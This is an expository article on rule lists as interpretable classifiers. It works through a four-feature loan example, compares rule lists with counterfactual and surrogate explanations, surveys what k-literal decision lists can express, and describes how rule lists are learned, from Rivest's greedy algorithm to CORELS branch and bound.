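# Rule lists as interpretable models: what they can express, and how clear they are beside counterfactual and surrogate explanations

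## Rule lists, counterfactuals and surrogates: what each one is

A rule list is a classifier made of if-then rules in a fixed order, with a default answer at the end. Each case gets the answer of the first rule whose conditions all hold. Rivest introduced the representation in *Learning Decision Lists* (1987), and theorists still call it a "decision list". Ignatiev and Marques-Silva observe in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) that most of the recent interest in rule lists rests on the view that people can read them. Readability matters to lenders, courts and hospitals, which may have to justify a model's decisions.

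Many other models, such as deep neural networks, are too complicated for anyone to read, so researchers have built methods for explaining them after training. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the case that would have altered the decision. A surrogate explanation uses a simpler model whose outputs mostly match those of the original. Both are alternatives to the rule list for telling a person why a decision was made.

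### Features, rules and order

A classifier takes a case described by features, such as income or age, and returns one of a fixed number of classes. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva write the classifier as a total function from the set of all possible combinations of feature values to the set of classes. "Total" means that every combination gets a class, including those that never occurred in the training data. Much of the theory assumes two classes and features that are either true or false.

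A literal is a single condition on one feature, such as "income at least 40,000", or its negation. A rule consists of one or more literals joined by "and", plus an output. The rule fires when all its literals hold for a case. The default rule has no literals, so it fires for any case, and it decides every case for which no earlier rule fires.

Rivest defines a decision list as a sequence of pairs (f₁, v₁), …, (fᵣ, vᵣ), where each f is a conjunction of literals, each v is 0 or 1, and the last f is always true. For an input x, the list outputs the v paired with the first f that x satisfies. Rivest suggested thinking of a decision list as a programmer's chain of "if, else if, else", or as a general pattern with exceptions, where the exceptions come early in the list and the general pattern comes late.

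Learned lists can be very short. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, give one that their algorithm, CORELS, found in data on defendants from Broward County, Florida. The task was to predict whether a person would reoffend within two years. The list predicts yes for men aged 18 to 20, then yes for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, then yes for anyone with more than three priors, and no for everybody else. That is the entire model. A man of 19 with five priors satisfies two of its rules, but only the earlier one decides his case. (Here the two rules happen to agree.)

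A decision tree tests one feature at a time, and each result leads either to another test or to an output. *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis* (2015) describes a decision list as a one-sided decision tree, since a rule that fires always ends the process. A decision set is an unordered collection of if-then rules, so it needs a way to settle cases where two rules fire and give different outputs.

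### A loan list and two applicants

The following rule list is the example throughout. It decides loan applications using four yes-or-no features: whether the applicant has missed a payment, has high debt, has a good income and owns a home.

1. If missed payment and high debt, deny.
2. Else if good income, approve.
3. Else if home owner and not high debt, approve.
4. Else deny.

Ana has missed a payment and has high debt. She does not have a good income, but she owns her home. Both literals of rule 1 hold, so rule 1 fires and the output is "deny", regardless of her income or whether she owns her home.

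Ben has never missed a payment, but he has high debt, no good income and no home. Rule 1 does not fire because one of its two literals is false. Rule 2 fails on income, and Rule 3 fails because Ben has no home and has high debt. The default therefore applies, and the output is again "deny". Ben is denied because he met none of the conditions for approval, not because a rule identified grounds for denial.

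Rule 3 applies only when rules 1 and 2 have not fired, so it covers fewer applicants than meet its written condition, "home owner, no high debt". Rule 1 never fires for an applicant without high debt, so rule 3 in effect means "home owner, no high debt, no good income". A home owner with a good income and no high debt also gets a loan, but through rule 2.

Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016), in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, make the same point with a list for medical diagnosis. Its third rule assigns diabetes to patients aged 60 or over whose body mass index is above a threshold. Because the rule applies only when the first two have failed, it also requires that the patient is not a smoker aged 50 or over with a respiratory illness, and is not at risk of depression. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) notes that ordered lists may be harder to interpret than ordinary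 rules for this reason. The dependence between rules is also useful for modelling. *Directional Decision Lists* (2015) points out that it lets a list capture interactions between features without stating them, since each rule applies only when all the rules above it have failed.

Four yes-or-no features give sixteen possible kinds of applicant. Rule 1 decides four of them, rule 2 six, rule 3 two and the default four. The list approves eight kinds and denies eight. Swapping rules 1 and 2 would change the output for exactly two kinds: applicants with a missed payment, high debt and a good income, with or without a home. In a decision set containing the same rules, both rules would apply to these applicants and give different outputs. In their experiments, Lakkaraju and colleagues resolve such conflicts by using the rule with the better score on the training data. Across their datasets, between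 14% and 22% of cases needed either this tie-break or the default label.

### What makes a model differentiable

A model is differentiable if its output changes smoothly with its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Logistic regression is the simplest case. For the loan problem, it would multiply each of the four features by a weight, add the results to a constant to get a score s, and turn the score into a probability of approval, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A slightly larger weight on "good income" gives a slightly different probability, so we can compute how fast the model's error on past cases rises or falls as each weight changes. Gradient descent uses these rates to move every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, then repeats. A neural network stacks many layers of similar sums, sometimes with millions of weights, and learns the same way. The features can still be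 yes or no, because the output only has to change smoothly with the weights.

A rule list has nothing comparable to adjust. There is no halfway point between the literals "high debt" and "home owner", or between putting a rule first and putting it second. Numerical thresholds do not help much either. If a rule's income requirement rises from 40,000 to 40,001, usually no applicant's output changes, and any output that does change jumps straight to a different value. The rate of change is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent has no direction to follow.

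Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?*, describe rule learning as a discrete problem that gradient methods can approach only through a relaxation, which replaces hard choices with smooth approximations. In their own system, conditions hold to a degree. A person of 27 meets the condition "young or younger" to degree 0.92, and the truth of a whole rule is the product of the truths of its conditions. Another system they discuss, NeuRules, starts with smooth versions of the thresholds, conjunctions and order of a rule list, and hardens them as training proceeds. A rule list can therefore be treated as a differentiable model, at least during training, although the finished list is still discrete, with hard conditions and a fixed order.

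### Reading a model and explaining it afterwards

Anyone who has the loan list can work out the answer for every applicant and see the steps that lead to it. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, use "transparency" and "interpretability" for this kind of direct understanding, which typically assumes full access to the model, and they include rule lists among their examples. They use "explainability" for techniques that explain a model's predictions, generally after training and sometimes with no access beyond submitting inputs and seeing outputs. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) makes the same distinction between intrinsic and post hoc approaches. It also separates global accounts, which describe how a model behaves overall, from local ones, which concern a single case.

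Whether people can read a model depends on whether it is disclosed as well as on its form. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) counts a function as a black box if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if it is proprietary. If the lender kept the four rules secret, they would be a black box to Ana, however simple they were.

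Post hoc methods also work on readable models, and Ignatiev and Marques-Silva argue that some rule lists need them. But these methods are mainly used on models that people can't read. Suppose the lender runs a neural network that gives the same output as the loan list for all sixteen kinds of applicant. Ana and Ben are still denied, but the lender has no rules to show them.

**Counterfactual explanations.** The lender could tell Ana, "Without high debt, we would have approved you." This is easy to check against the list. If her debt were not high and everything else stayed the same, rules 1 and 2 would not apply, rule 3 would, and the output would be "approve".

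Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave counterfactual explanations their standard form. Such an explanation states that the model returned a certain output because certain variables had certain values, and that the output would have been different if those variables had had other values and the rest had stayed the same. Their example is also about a loan, which an applicant with an income of £30,000 is refused but would have got with £45,000. Ideally the change is as small as possible, giving what they call the "closest possible world", a phrase from philosophy. They add that several different counterfactuals may help a person more than the single closest one, because some features are easier to change than others. They want these explanations to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show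 them what to change for next time.

A counterfactual describes how the output depends on facts about the applicant. It doesn't describe the model's inner workings, so the lender can give one for a neural network as easily as for a list. It is a claim about the model, not the world, so it doesn't imply that Ana could pay off her debt without selling her home. It also applies to only one case. Ben has high debt too, but without it he would still fall through to the default.

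**Surrogate explanations.** The lender could also tell Ana, "We deny people with high debt and approve the others." This rule is itself a model, much simpler than the network. Rudin says "explanation" most commonly means a separate model like this, which is supposed to replicate most of a black box's behaviour. She thinks the word is wrong and would prefer "summaries of predictions", since a surrogate can match the outputs while using quite different features.

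Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the model agree. If each of the sixteen kinds of applicant counts equally, the sentence about debt has a fidelity of 12 out of 16, or 75%. It wrongly implies that the model denies people with high debt who have a good income and no missed payment, and that it approves people without high debt who have neither a good income nor a home.

A surrogate with more conditions could remove these errors, but it would be harder to understand. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) frames the design problem as choosing the surrogate that minimises the sum of its mismatch with the model and λ times its complexity, which might be the number of rules or the depth of a tree. The weight λ sets how much mismatch we accept in exchange for a simpler surrogate. A global surrogate has to match the model across all inputs, while a local one only needs to match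 it near a particular case. The sentence about debt does much better as a local surrogate for Ana. It gives the right output for her and for the four kinds of applicant who differ from her in exactly one feature.

Side by side, the three forms look like this for Ana:

| Form | What Ana would read | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Rule list | The four rules, with rule 1 marked: "missed payment and high debt, deny" | All sixteen kinds of applicant, without error, when the list is the model |
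| Counterfactual | "Without high debt, we would have approved you." | Applicants with Ana's four feature values |
| Surrogate | "We deny people with high debt and approve the others." | Offered for all sixteen kinds, correct for twelve |

The surrogate in the table is itself a rule list, with one rule and a default. A rule list is defined by its form and a surrogate by its use, so the same rule list can be the model that makes the decisions or an approximate description of another model. Ana can't tell from the wording which one she has.

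## Which yes-or-no functions a rule list can express

A lender could approve or deny each of the sixteen kinds of applicant in the loan example, so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible lending policies. A rule list can express any of them by using one rule for each kind of applicant the lender approves, with all four features in its conditions, and ending with "else deny". But that list is only a lookup table, and with 20 features it could have a million rules.

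The more useful question is what rule lists can express when their rules are short. Theorists write k-DL for the set of functions that some rule list with at most k literals per rule can express. The loan list never uses more than two literals in a rule, so its policy belongs to 2-DL. The limit applies to the length of each rule, and the list can have any number of rules. (Some authors use "decision list" only for lists with one literal per rule, as Rossman (2020), in *Shrinkage of Decision Lists and DNF Formulas*, points out, so statements about "decision lists" in the literature don't always concern the same thing.)

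### Formulas and trees as rule lists

Rivest compared k-DL with three older ways of writing a yes-or-no function. A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is a series of conjunctions, called terms, joined by "or". It is in k-DNF if no term has more than k literals. A formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF) is a series of clauses joined by "and", where each clause is a series of literals joined by "or". It is in k-CNF if no clause has more than k literals. A decision tree has depth k if it tests at most k features on the way to any leaf, the end point that holds the output.

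The loan policy has all three forms:

- **DNF:** approve if (good income and no missed payment) or (good income and no high debt) or (home owner and no high debt).
- **CNF:** approve if (no missed payment or no high debt) and (good income or home owner) and (good income or no high debt).
- **Tree:** test debt first. With high debt, approve only applicants who have a good income and no missed payment. Without it, approve anyone who has a good income or a home.

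The two formulas need only two literals per term or clause, but the tree has depth three. A tree of depth two could not represent the policy, because it could test at most three features and the policy depends on all four.

Rivest's proof that k-DL contains all three classes takes four steps.

1. **From DNF to a list.** Turn each term into a rule with the output "yes" and add the default "no". If any term holds, some rule fires and the output is "yes". The rules can go in any order because they all have the same output.
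2. **From a list to its opposite.** Swap "yes" and "no" in every rule, including the default. The same rule fires for each input as before, so the new list gives the opposite answer everywhere. The rules haven't become any longer.
3. **From CNF to a list.** The negation of "(a or b) and (c or d)" is "(not a and not b) or (not c and not d)". In general, negating a k-CNF formula gives a k-DNF formula. Step 1 turns that into a list, and step 2 reverses the list's answers.
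4. **From a tree to a list.** For each leaf marked "yes", write a term with the test results that lead there. A tree of depth k gives terms of at most k literals, so the result is in k-DNF and step 1 applies.

Applying step 3 to the CNF version of the loan policy gives a second rule list: deny if missed payment and high debt; else deny if no good income and no home; else deny if no good income and high debt; else approve. It makes the same sixteen decisions as the original list, but it has a specific rule for every denial and approves by default. Ben, whom the original list denied by default, now meets the second rule.

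When k is at least 1 and smaller than the number of features n, k-DL is strictly larger than each of the three classes. The function "at least one of the n features holds" is in 1-DNF, but it is not in k-CNF because its CNF formula needs a clause with all n literals. Similarly, "all n features hold" is in 1-CNF but not in k-DNF, because its DNF formula needs a term with all n literals. Since k-DL contains both functions, it goes beyond both k-CNF and k-DNF.

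With 20 features, rule lists with two literals per rule can express far more functions than trees of depth two. *Interpretable DNFs* (2025) gives an upper bound of n^(2ᵏ − 1) × 2^(2ᵏ) on the number of functions of n features that trees of depth k can express, because a full tree has 2ᵏ − 1 places for a feature and 2ᵏ leaves to label. For 20 features and depth two, the bound is 128,000. The rule lists can express at least 2¹⁹⁰ functions, because 20 features form 190 pairs and each set of pairs gives a different policy of the form "approve anyone who has both features of some pair in the set".

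Even so, 2-DL contains only a tiny fraction of the 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ functions on 20 features. Rivest bounds its size by counting the possible lists. Each term is either missing from the list, paired with "yes" or paired with "no", and the terms can come in any order. With 801 terms of at most two literals, counting the empty one, this gives fewer than 2⁷⁹⁰⁰ functions.

### A false step in Rivest's proof

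Rivest also stated that k-DL contains functions that are in neither k-DNF nor k-CNF whenever the number of features, n, is at least three and k is smaller than n. The theorem is true, but Kohavi and Benson (1993), in *Research Note on Decision Lists*, found that its proof depends on a false claim.

An implicant of a function is a term that guarantees the output "yes", and it is prime if removing any of its literals would break the guarantee. Rivest claimed that a function with a prime implicant of t literals can't have a DNF formula whose terms all have fewer than t literals. Kohavi and Benson gave a counterexample, a function of five features that has a prime implicant of four literals but can be written in DNF with at most three literals per term.

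The formula "(x and a and b) or (not x and c and d)" outputs "yes" whenever a, b, c and d all hold, whatever x is. Dropping any of the four conditions breaks that guarantee, so "a and b and c and d" is a prime implicant. The formula doesn't have to include it as a term, because the two existing terms already cover every input where all four hold.

A prime implicant is essential if it covers at least one input that no other prime implicant covers. Removing surplus literals turns any DNF formula into an equivalent one made only of prime implicants, which must include every essential one. Since removing literals only shortens terms, a function with an essential prime implicant of t literals has no DNF formula whose terms all have fewer than t literals.

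Kohavi and Benson then proved a stronger result than Rivest's theorem. Their proof uses a function that returns the value of x₁, except when x₂ to xₙ all hold, in which case it returns the opposite of x₁. A rule list can express this function with at most two literals per rule. For each i from 2 to n, the list has the rules "if x₁ and not xᵢ, yes" and "if not x₁ and not xᵢ, no". It then ends with the rule "if not x₁, yes" and the default "no".

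When x₁ is false and every other feature is true, the output is "yes", but changing any single feature makes it "no". A DNF term that covers this input but omits a feature would also cover the input that differs only in that feature, and give it the wrong output. A DNF formula therefore needs a term with all n literals. When every feature is true, the output is "no", and changing any single feature makes it "yes", so a CNF formula needs a clause with all n literals too. So for every k from 2 to n − 1, this function is in k-DL but in neither k-DNF nor k-CNF.

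For k = 1, Rivest's own example survives: "if x₁, no; else if x₂, yes; else if x₃, yes; else no".

### One-literal lists are weighted sums

Let x₁ stand for a missed payment, x₂ for a good income and x₃ for owning a home. Rivest's example is then a loan policy with one literal per rule, and a weighted sum can reproduce it. Give the three rules weights of 8, 4 and 2 and the default a weight of 1, with a minus sign wherever the output is "deny":

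score = −8 × (missed payment) + 4 × (good income) + 2 × (home owner) − 1

The lender approves if the score is positive. An applicant with a missed payment, a good income and a home scores −8 + 4 + 2 − 1 = −3, so the answer is "deny", as in the list. The first rule whose condition holds decides the sign, because its weight is larger in absolute value than all the later weights combined. A negated literal enters the sum as 1 minus the feature.

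Every one-literal list is therefore a linear threshold function, meaning it outputs "yes" exactly when a weighted sum of the features exceeds a fixed number. Logistic regression with a cut-off makes decisions of the same form. Krause (2006), in *On the computational power of Boolean decision lists*, gives the doubling weights for lists with any kind of test, and Dahiya and colleagues (2023), in *Linear threshold functions in decision lists, decision trees, and depth-2 circuits*, call them a folklore technique.

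The weights grow quickly under this scheme, and a list with 30 rules needs a first weight of about a billion. Some lists need such large weights. One example is the function that finds the last feature that holds and answers "yes" if its position is odd. A one-literal list expresses it by going through the features from last to first with alternating outputs, but a bound by Beigel, cited by Krause, implies that any weighted sum for this function needs weights that grow exponentially with the number of features. *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning Algorithms* allows products of features in the sum and keeps both the weights and the number of features per product relatively low.

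Some linear threshold functions cannot be written as one-literal lists. Majority of three, for example, is "yes" when at least two of three features hold, so a sum with equal weights expresses it. A one-literal list cannot, because its first rule would have to fix the output from a single feature, and no single feature settles the majority. *Decision lists and related Boolean functions* shows that one-literal lists coincide with a fragment of the threshold functions.

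### Why majority and parity need long rules

The argument about majority also applies to longer rules. If a rule list with at most k literals per rule computes a non-constant function, its first rule can't be the default, so that rule has at least one literal. Every input that satisfies the first rule's literals gets its output, because no rule comes before it. Every non-constant function in k-DL is therefore constant on some region defined by fixing at most k features.

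The loan policy fails this test for k = 1, because no single fact from the four, such as high debt or a good income, settles the decision. Any rule list for the policy therefore needs at least one rule with two or more literals, however long the list is.

For majority on n features, with n odd, fixing (n − 1)/2 of them doesn't determine the output, which is still "yes" if all the remaining features hold and "no" if none does. The first rule therefore needs at least (n + 1)/2 literals. Rules of that length are also enough, since the list can have a "yes" rule for every group of (n + 1)/2 features, followed by the default "no". With five features, this gives ten rules of three literals each. With 25 features, it gives more than five million rules of 13 literals, while a linear model still only has to count how many features hold.

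Parity is "yes" when an odd number of features hold. Changing any one feature changes the output, so a rule that omits even one feature covers both "yes" and "no" inputs. The first rule in the list must therefore name all n features, and a list of only shorter rules cannot express parity. A decision tree also has to test every feature.

Passing the test doesn't guarantee that short rules can express the whole function. The function "yes if x₁ holds, otherwise the parity of the other features" is constant when x₁ holds, so a list could begin with a one-literal rule. But setting x₁ to "no" in a k-DL list for this function leaves a k-DL list for the parity of n − 1 features, which needs rules of n − 1 literals. The function left after fixing any set of features must therefore pass the test too.

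### What the order of the rules adds

The order of the rules doesn't matter in a list made from a DNF formula, because they all have the same output. Order matters when "yes" and "no" rules alternate, and such a list can be exponentially shorter than any equivalent DNF or CNF formula.

The standard example is comparing two numbers x and y, each written as n binary digits, to decide whether x is at least as large as y. Krause does this with a list that starts at the highest digit. If x has a 1 there and y has a 0, the answer is "yes". If x has a 0 and y has a 1, the answer is "no". If the digits are equal, neither rule fires, and the next two rules compare the next digit. If all digits are equal, the default answer is "yes". For x = 101 and y = 110, the first digits match and the second digit of y is larger, so the fourth rule fires and gives "no".

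This takes 2n rules of two literals each, plus the default. Each rule can be this short because it fires only when all the higher digits are equal, so it doesn't have to state that condition.

A DNF formula for the same function needs at least 2ⁿ terms. The formula must output "yes" for each of the 2ⁿ inputs in which both numbers are the same. Suppose one term covered both (a, a) and (b, b), with a smaller than b. Its conditions on each number would hold for both a and b, so the term would also cover (a, b). The formula would then output "yes" for (a, b), which is wrong because a is not at least as large as b. So each term can cover only one of the equal pairs. A similar argument works for CNF. For 32-digit numbers, the rule list has 64 rules and a default, but a DNF formula has more than four billion terms.

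Krause also compared rule lists with weighted votes over parities, in which each vote is the parity of some set of features. Short DNF and CNF formulas translate into such votes with moderate weights, but some short rule lists don't. Suppose the features come in n pairs, and the function finds the last pair in which both features hold and answers "yes" if that pair's position is odd. A rule list can compute this with one two-literal rule per pair, ordered from last to first. Krause proved that the weights in any vote over parities for this function must grow exponentially in some power of n. If each pair becomes a group of n features, the number of parities must also grow that way, however large the weights are. A well-known algorithm for learning DNF formulas relies on votes with moderate weights, so it may not extend to rule lists.

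### The loan list is beyond a linear model

Number comparison separates rule lists from DNF and CNF formulas, but not from linear models, because a weighted sum can easily compare two numbers by giving each digit its place value and subtracting y from x. The loan list does separate rule lists from linear models, because no linear model on its four features can make the same sixteen decisions.

To see why, write each applicant as four digits for missed payment, high debt, good income and home, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

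| Applicant | Missed payment | High debt | Good income | Home | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | approve (rule 3) |
| Q | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | approve (rule 2) |
| R | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | deny (rule 1) |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | deny (default) |

Adding P and Q column by column gives (1, 1, 1, 1), and so does adding R and S. Whatever its weights, a linear model must therefore give P and Q the same total score as R and S. But P and Q would both have to score above the cut-off, and R and S would both have to score at or below it, which is a contradiction because the first total would then be larger.

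A logistic regression on these features will therefore get at least one of the four wrong, however much data the lender has, because the effect of debt depends on the other features. Among applicants with a good income, high debt turns approval into denial only for those who have missed a payment.

The lender could fix this by giving the model two more features, "missed payment and high debt" and "home owner and no high debt". The doubling weights then work as before: −8 for the first new feature, 4 for good income, 2 for the second new feature and −1 for the constant. Any rule list becomes a linear model in this way if each rule's condition is available as a feature. Finding the right conjunctions is difficult, since 20 features give 760 conjunctions of exactly two literals.

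So neither family contains the other. The loan list needs only two literals per rule and no linear model can match it, while majority is about the simplest linear model there is and needs rules that name more than half the features. (Numerical features give linear models a further advantage, because their boundaries can run diagonally.)

### Shorter rules or fewer rules

A rule list can be hard to read because its rules are long or because it has many of them. The width of a list is the number of literals in its longest rule, and its size is the number of rules. Reducing one can increase the other.

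Suppose a lender approves anyone who meets all five conditions in group A or all five in group B. The obvious list has two rules of five literals each and a default. One of Rivest's corollaries implies that two literals per rule are also enough. An applicant is denied exactly when they fail at least one condition in each group, so the list can have a "deny" rule for each pair of unmet conditions, one from A and one from B, with "approve" as the default. This list has shorter rules, but it has 25 of them, and few people would prefer it to the first.

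Rossman notes that every decision tree with m leaves has an equivalent rule list with m rules, and also an equivalent list of width at most log₂ m, rounded up. One construction achieves both. A tree with m leaves must have a leaf at depth log₂ m or less. The path to that leaf becomes the first rule, the leaf is removed, and the process repeats on the remaining tree. A lopsided tree with 64 leaves could be 63 tests deep, yet its list needs at most six literals per rule. Here too, the rules can be short because their order supplies conditions that the tree would have to test again on the way to each leaf.

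Lists can be much simpler if a few errors are acceptable. Lovett, Wu and Zhang (2020), in *Decision list compression by mild random restrictions*, call one list an ε-approximation of another if they disagree on at most a fraction ε of all possible inputs. Removing long rules from a list with few rules changes the output on few inputs, because a rule with w literals can fire on at most a fraction 2⁻ʷ of them. In a list of 100 rules, for example, deleting every rule with 14 or more literals changes the output on less than 1% of inputs.

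Shortening a list of narrow rules is harder. Lovett and colleagues proved, as their main result, that any list of width w has an ε-approximation of the same width with (2 + (1/w) log(1/ε)) to the power O(w) rules, where O(w) means at most a constant times w. The method keeps the rules that fire most often, in their original order. The bound doesn't depend on the number of features, and it is the best possible apart from the constant.

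An exactly equivalent list can need far more rules. *Decision list compression by mild random restrictions* also proves that, when n is more than 2w, for some lists of width w, any exact equivalent of the same width has at least C(n, w)/n² rules, where C(n, w) is the number of ways to choose w features out of n. For 100 features and five literals per rule, that minimum is over 7,500 rules.

These approximation results count every combination of feature values equally. Real applicants aren't spread evenly over them, so a rule that covers one combination in 16,000 might cover a common kind of applicant. A lender would have to check how often each rule fires on actual applications before deleting it.

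### Lists whose tests are weighted sums

Rivest's rules test conjunctions, but an ordered list can use other tests. In a linear decision list, each test asks whether a weighted sum of the features exceeds a cut-off. Majority takes a single rule and a default. Parity, which needs all n literals in an ordinary rule, also becomes easy to express. For four features, the list is "if at least four hold, no; else if at least three hold, yes; else if at least two hold, no; else if at least one holds, yes; else no".

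Linear decision lists include both ordinary rule lists and linear models, since a conjunction is a linear threshold. For example, "a and b" holds when a + b is more than 1.5. Linear decision lists are somewhat harder to read than ordinary rule lists, because a person may have to add up 20 weighted features to find out whether the first rule fires, and then do it again for the second.

Linear decision lists have limits too. In *Lower bounds for linear decision lists*, Chattopadhyay, Mahajan and colleagues (2019) proved that, for large enough n, any such list needs at least 2^(0.18n) rules to determine whether two strings of n binary digits differ in more than half their positions.

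Their proof resembles the earlier argument about the first rule. Consider a table whose rows are all possible first strings and whose columns are all possible second strings. A linear test adds a number that depends on the row to a number that depends on the column. When the rows and columns are sorted by these numbers, the inputs that pass the test gather in one corner of the table and those that fail gather in the opposite corner. So either the test succeeds throughout a large block, and the function is constant there, or it fails throughout a large block, and the same argument applies to the next rule within that block. A short list must therefore leave a large block on which the function is constant. Chattopadhyay and colleagues showed that the function has no constant square block with more than about 2^(0.82n) of the 2ⁿ rows and as many columns, which gives the bound on the number of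 rules.

Dahiya and colleagues explain that a linear decision list translates into a circuit with two layers of threshold units. Each unit in the first layer carries out one rule's test, and a single output unit combines the results with weights that double from rule to rule. The circuit is a small neural network with hard thresholds in place of smooth functions.

Dahiya and colleagues also studied lists whose rules test whether a weighted sum equals a given number. These are even more powerful than linear decision lists. Given n pairs of binary strings, such a list needs only n rules to determine whether at least one pair matches, whereas a linear decision list needs exponentially many. When they published this result in 2023, nobody had proved that any specific function requires a long list of this kind.

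## How rule lists are learned without gradients

A lender with records of past loans might want a rule list that predicts who will repay. Gradient descent cannot fit a rule list directly, because the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the choice and order of the rules are discrete.

The alternative is to search among possible lists. With 100 candidate rules, there are 100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96 ordered lists of five, or about 9.0 billion. Many problems have more candidates than that, since just twenty yes-or-no features give 800 conjunctions of one or two literals, enough for more than 300 trillion lists of five. Each of the methods below must avoid trying them all.

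### Rivest's greedy algorithm

Rivest gave an algorithm that builds a list from the top, one rule at a time. A term is pure if it covers at least one of the remaining examples and all the remaining examples it covers have the same output. The algorithm searches the terms of at most k literals until it finds a pure one, adds it to the list with that output, removes the examples it covers, and repeats until no examples remain.

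Suppose the lender has one example of each of the sixteen kinds of applicant, with the decisions of the loan list, and k is 2. No single literal is pure at first. If the algorithm picks "good income and no missed payment", it removes four approved applicants. Everyone with high debt among the remaining twelve was denied, so "high debt" is now pure by itself. Continuing in this way gives:

1. If good income and no missed payment, approve.
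2. Else if high debt, deny.
3. Else if good income, approve.
4. Else if home owner, approve.
5. Else deny.

This list makes the same sixteen decisions as the original. It has one more rule, but only its first rule needs two literals.

If some list in k-DL fits all the examples, the algorithm never has to go back and change a rule. That list also fits whichever examples remain at any stage, and the first of its rules to cover any of them must be pure. So the algorithm can always find a pure term, whatever it chose earlier. For a fixed k, the number of terms grows only polynomially with the number of features, so the algorithm is fast.

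A list that fits the past can still do badly on new cases. Rivest used a counting argument to limit this risk. If the number of examples is at least

(1/ε) × (ln |F| + ln (1/δ)),

where |F| is the number of functions in k-DL, then with probability at least 1 − δ every list in k-DL that fits the examples has an error of at most ε on new cases from the same source. For 20 features and k = 2, |F| is below 2⁷⁹⁰⁰, so about 110,000 examples are enough for 99% confidence in an error of at most 5%. The bound has to hold for any source of cases, so fewer may do in practice.

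All this assumes that some list in k-DL fits the data perfectly, which is rare with loan records. Two borrowers can have the same four features, yet one repays and the other doesn't. Any term that covers one of them also covers the other, so it can't be pure. The algorithm removes the examples it can, then reports that no list in k-DL fits and halts. Even when a wrong label doesn't stop the algorithm, the list may gain a rule that only reproduces the error. Rivest left learning from noisy labels as an open problem.

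The algorithm isn't designed to find a short list either. Finding the shortest list that fits the examples is NP-hard, so no known efficient method always finds it. Rivest suggested picking the pure term that covers the most examples, but this is only a rule of thumb.

### Accepting rules that are sometimes wrong

Sequential covering keeps Rivest's loop but accepts rules that are right most of the time. CN2 and RIPPER are well-known examples. Such a method typically grows a rule one literal at a time, choosing the literal that most improves the rule on the remaining cases. It then removes the cases the rule covers and starts the next rule. Angelino and colleagues describe RIPPER as growing rules, pruning them and then making local improvements. Pruning removes literals that fit only chance patterns in the training data.

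The order in which the method picks rules matters much more when rules can be wrong. Rivest's algorithm could pick any pure rule without harm. But a rule that is right for 90% of the cases it covers may remove cases that two later rules would have classified entirely correctly, and a greedy method doesn't revisit its earlier choices.

A method for noisy data must also decide when another rule is worth adding. The minimum description length principle measures this in bits. Suppose a sender wants to transmit the outcomes of past loans to someone who already knows the borrowers' features. The sender can transmit a rule list first and then use it to encode the outcomes more briefly, and the best list makes the whole message shortest. For 100 borrowers of whom half repaid, the outcomes alone take 100 bits. If a rule splits them into two groups of 50, with repayment rates of 90% and 10%, the outcomes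 take about 47 bits, so the rule is worth including if it takes fewer than 53 bits to write down. A rule that accounts for two odd cases would probably take more bits to write down than it saves. CLASSY, by Proença and van Leeuwen (2020), selects rule lists on this principle, although it still adds the rules greedily.

Bayesian methods express the same preference as a prior, a probability given to each possible list before seeing the data. The prior in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis* favours lists with few and short rules. A list's posterior probability combines this prior with how well the list predicts the data. There are too many lists to compute this for each one, so the method samples. It starts with one list, tries small changes such as adding, removing or moving a rule, and tends to accept those that raise the posterior. Angelino and colleagues think this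 works better for rule lists than for trees, because the space of lists is smaller and simpler and the search is less likely to get stuck. The result depends on the prior, and Xu, Walter and Vreeken (2025), in *Neural Rule Lists*, warn that a poor choice can reduce accuracy.

Neither greedy methods nor sampling can tell the lender whether a better list exists.

### CORELS and its lower bound

CORELS, the algorithm behind the Broward County list, starts with a fixed set of candidate conditions. Angelino and colleagues obtain these by mining, which means enumerating conjunctions that hold for enough of the training data. CORELS then only has to choose and order the conditions, because the data determine the outputs. Each rule captures the cases for which it is the first to fire, and its output is the majority label among them.

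The objective is

R = (share of training cases the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules, excluding the default).

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to correct more than 1% of the training cases to be worth adding.

CORELS uses branch and bound to find the list with the lowest R. It extends partial solutions and discards those that cannot lead to the best one. Each partial solution is a prefix, the first few rules of a list without its default. Later rules do not change the outputs for cases the prefix captures, so the prefix's mistakes on those cases and the penalty for its rules stay fixed. Their sum is therefore a lower bound on R for every list that starts with that prefix.

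Suppose the best list so far has R = 0.33, and CORELS reaches a three-rule prefix that already misclassifies 31% of the data. The prefix's lower bound is 0.31 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.34. Even if all later rules were perfect, no list beginning with these three rules could match 0.33, so CORELS discards the prefix and all its extensions. With 100 candidate rules, that removes 97 × 96 = 9,312 five-rule lists in one step, along with all the longer ones.

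CORELS would keep a prefix that misclassifies 29.5% of the data, because its bound is 0.325. But one more rule would raise the bound to 0.335, so CORELS would evaluate the prefix as a complete list and not extend it.

Several other results shrink the search:

- If the best R so far is 0.33 and λ is 0.01, no optimal list has more than 33 rules, because the penalty alone would exceed 0.33.
- Each rule in an optimal list must capture at least a share λ of the data. Deleting a rule saves λ, and the new errors can't exceed the share of cases that the rule captured.
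- Two prefixes with the same conditions in a different order capture the same cases and leave the same cases for later rules. CORELS therefore extends only the more accurate one. Five rules have 120 possible orders, and Angelino and colleagues could not solve most problems of reasonable size without this step.
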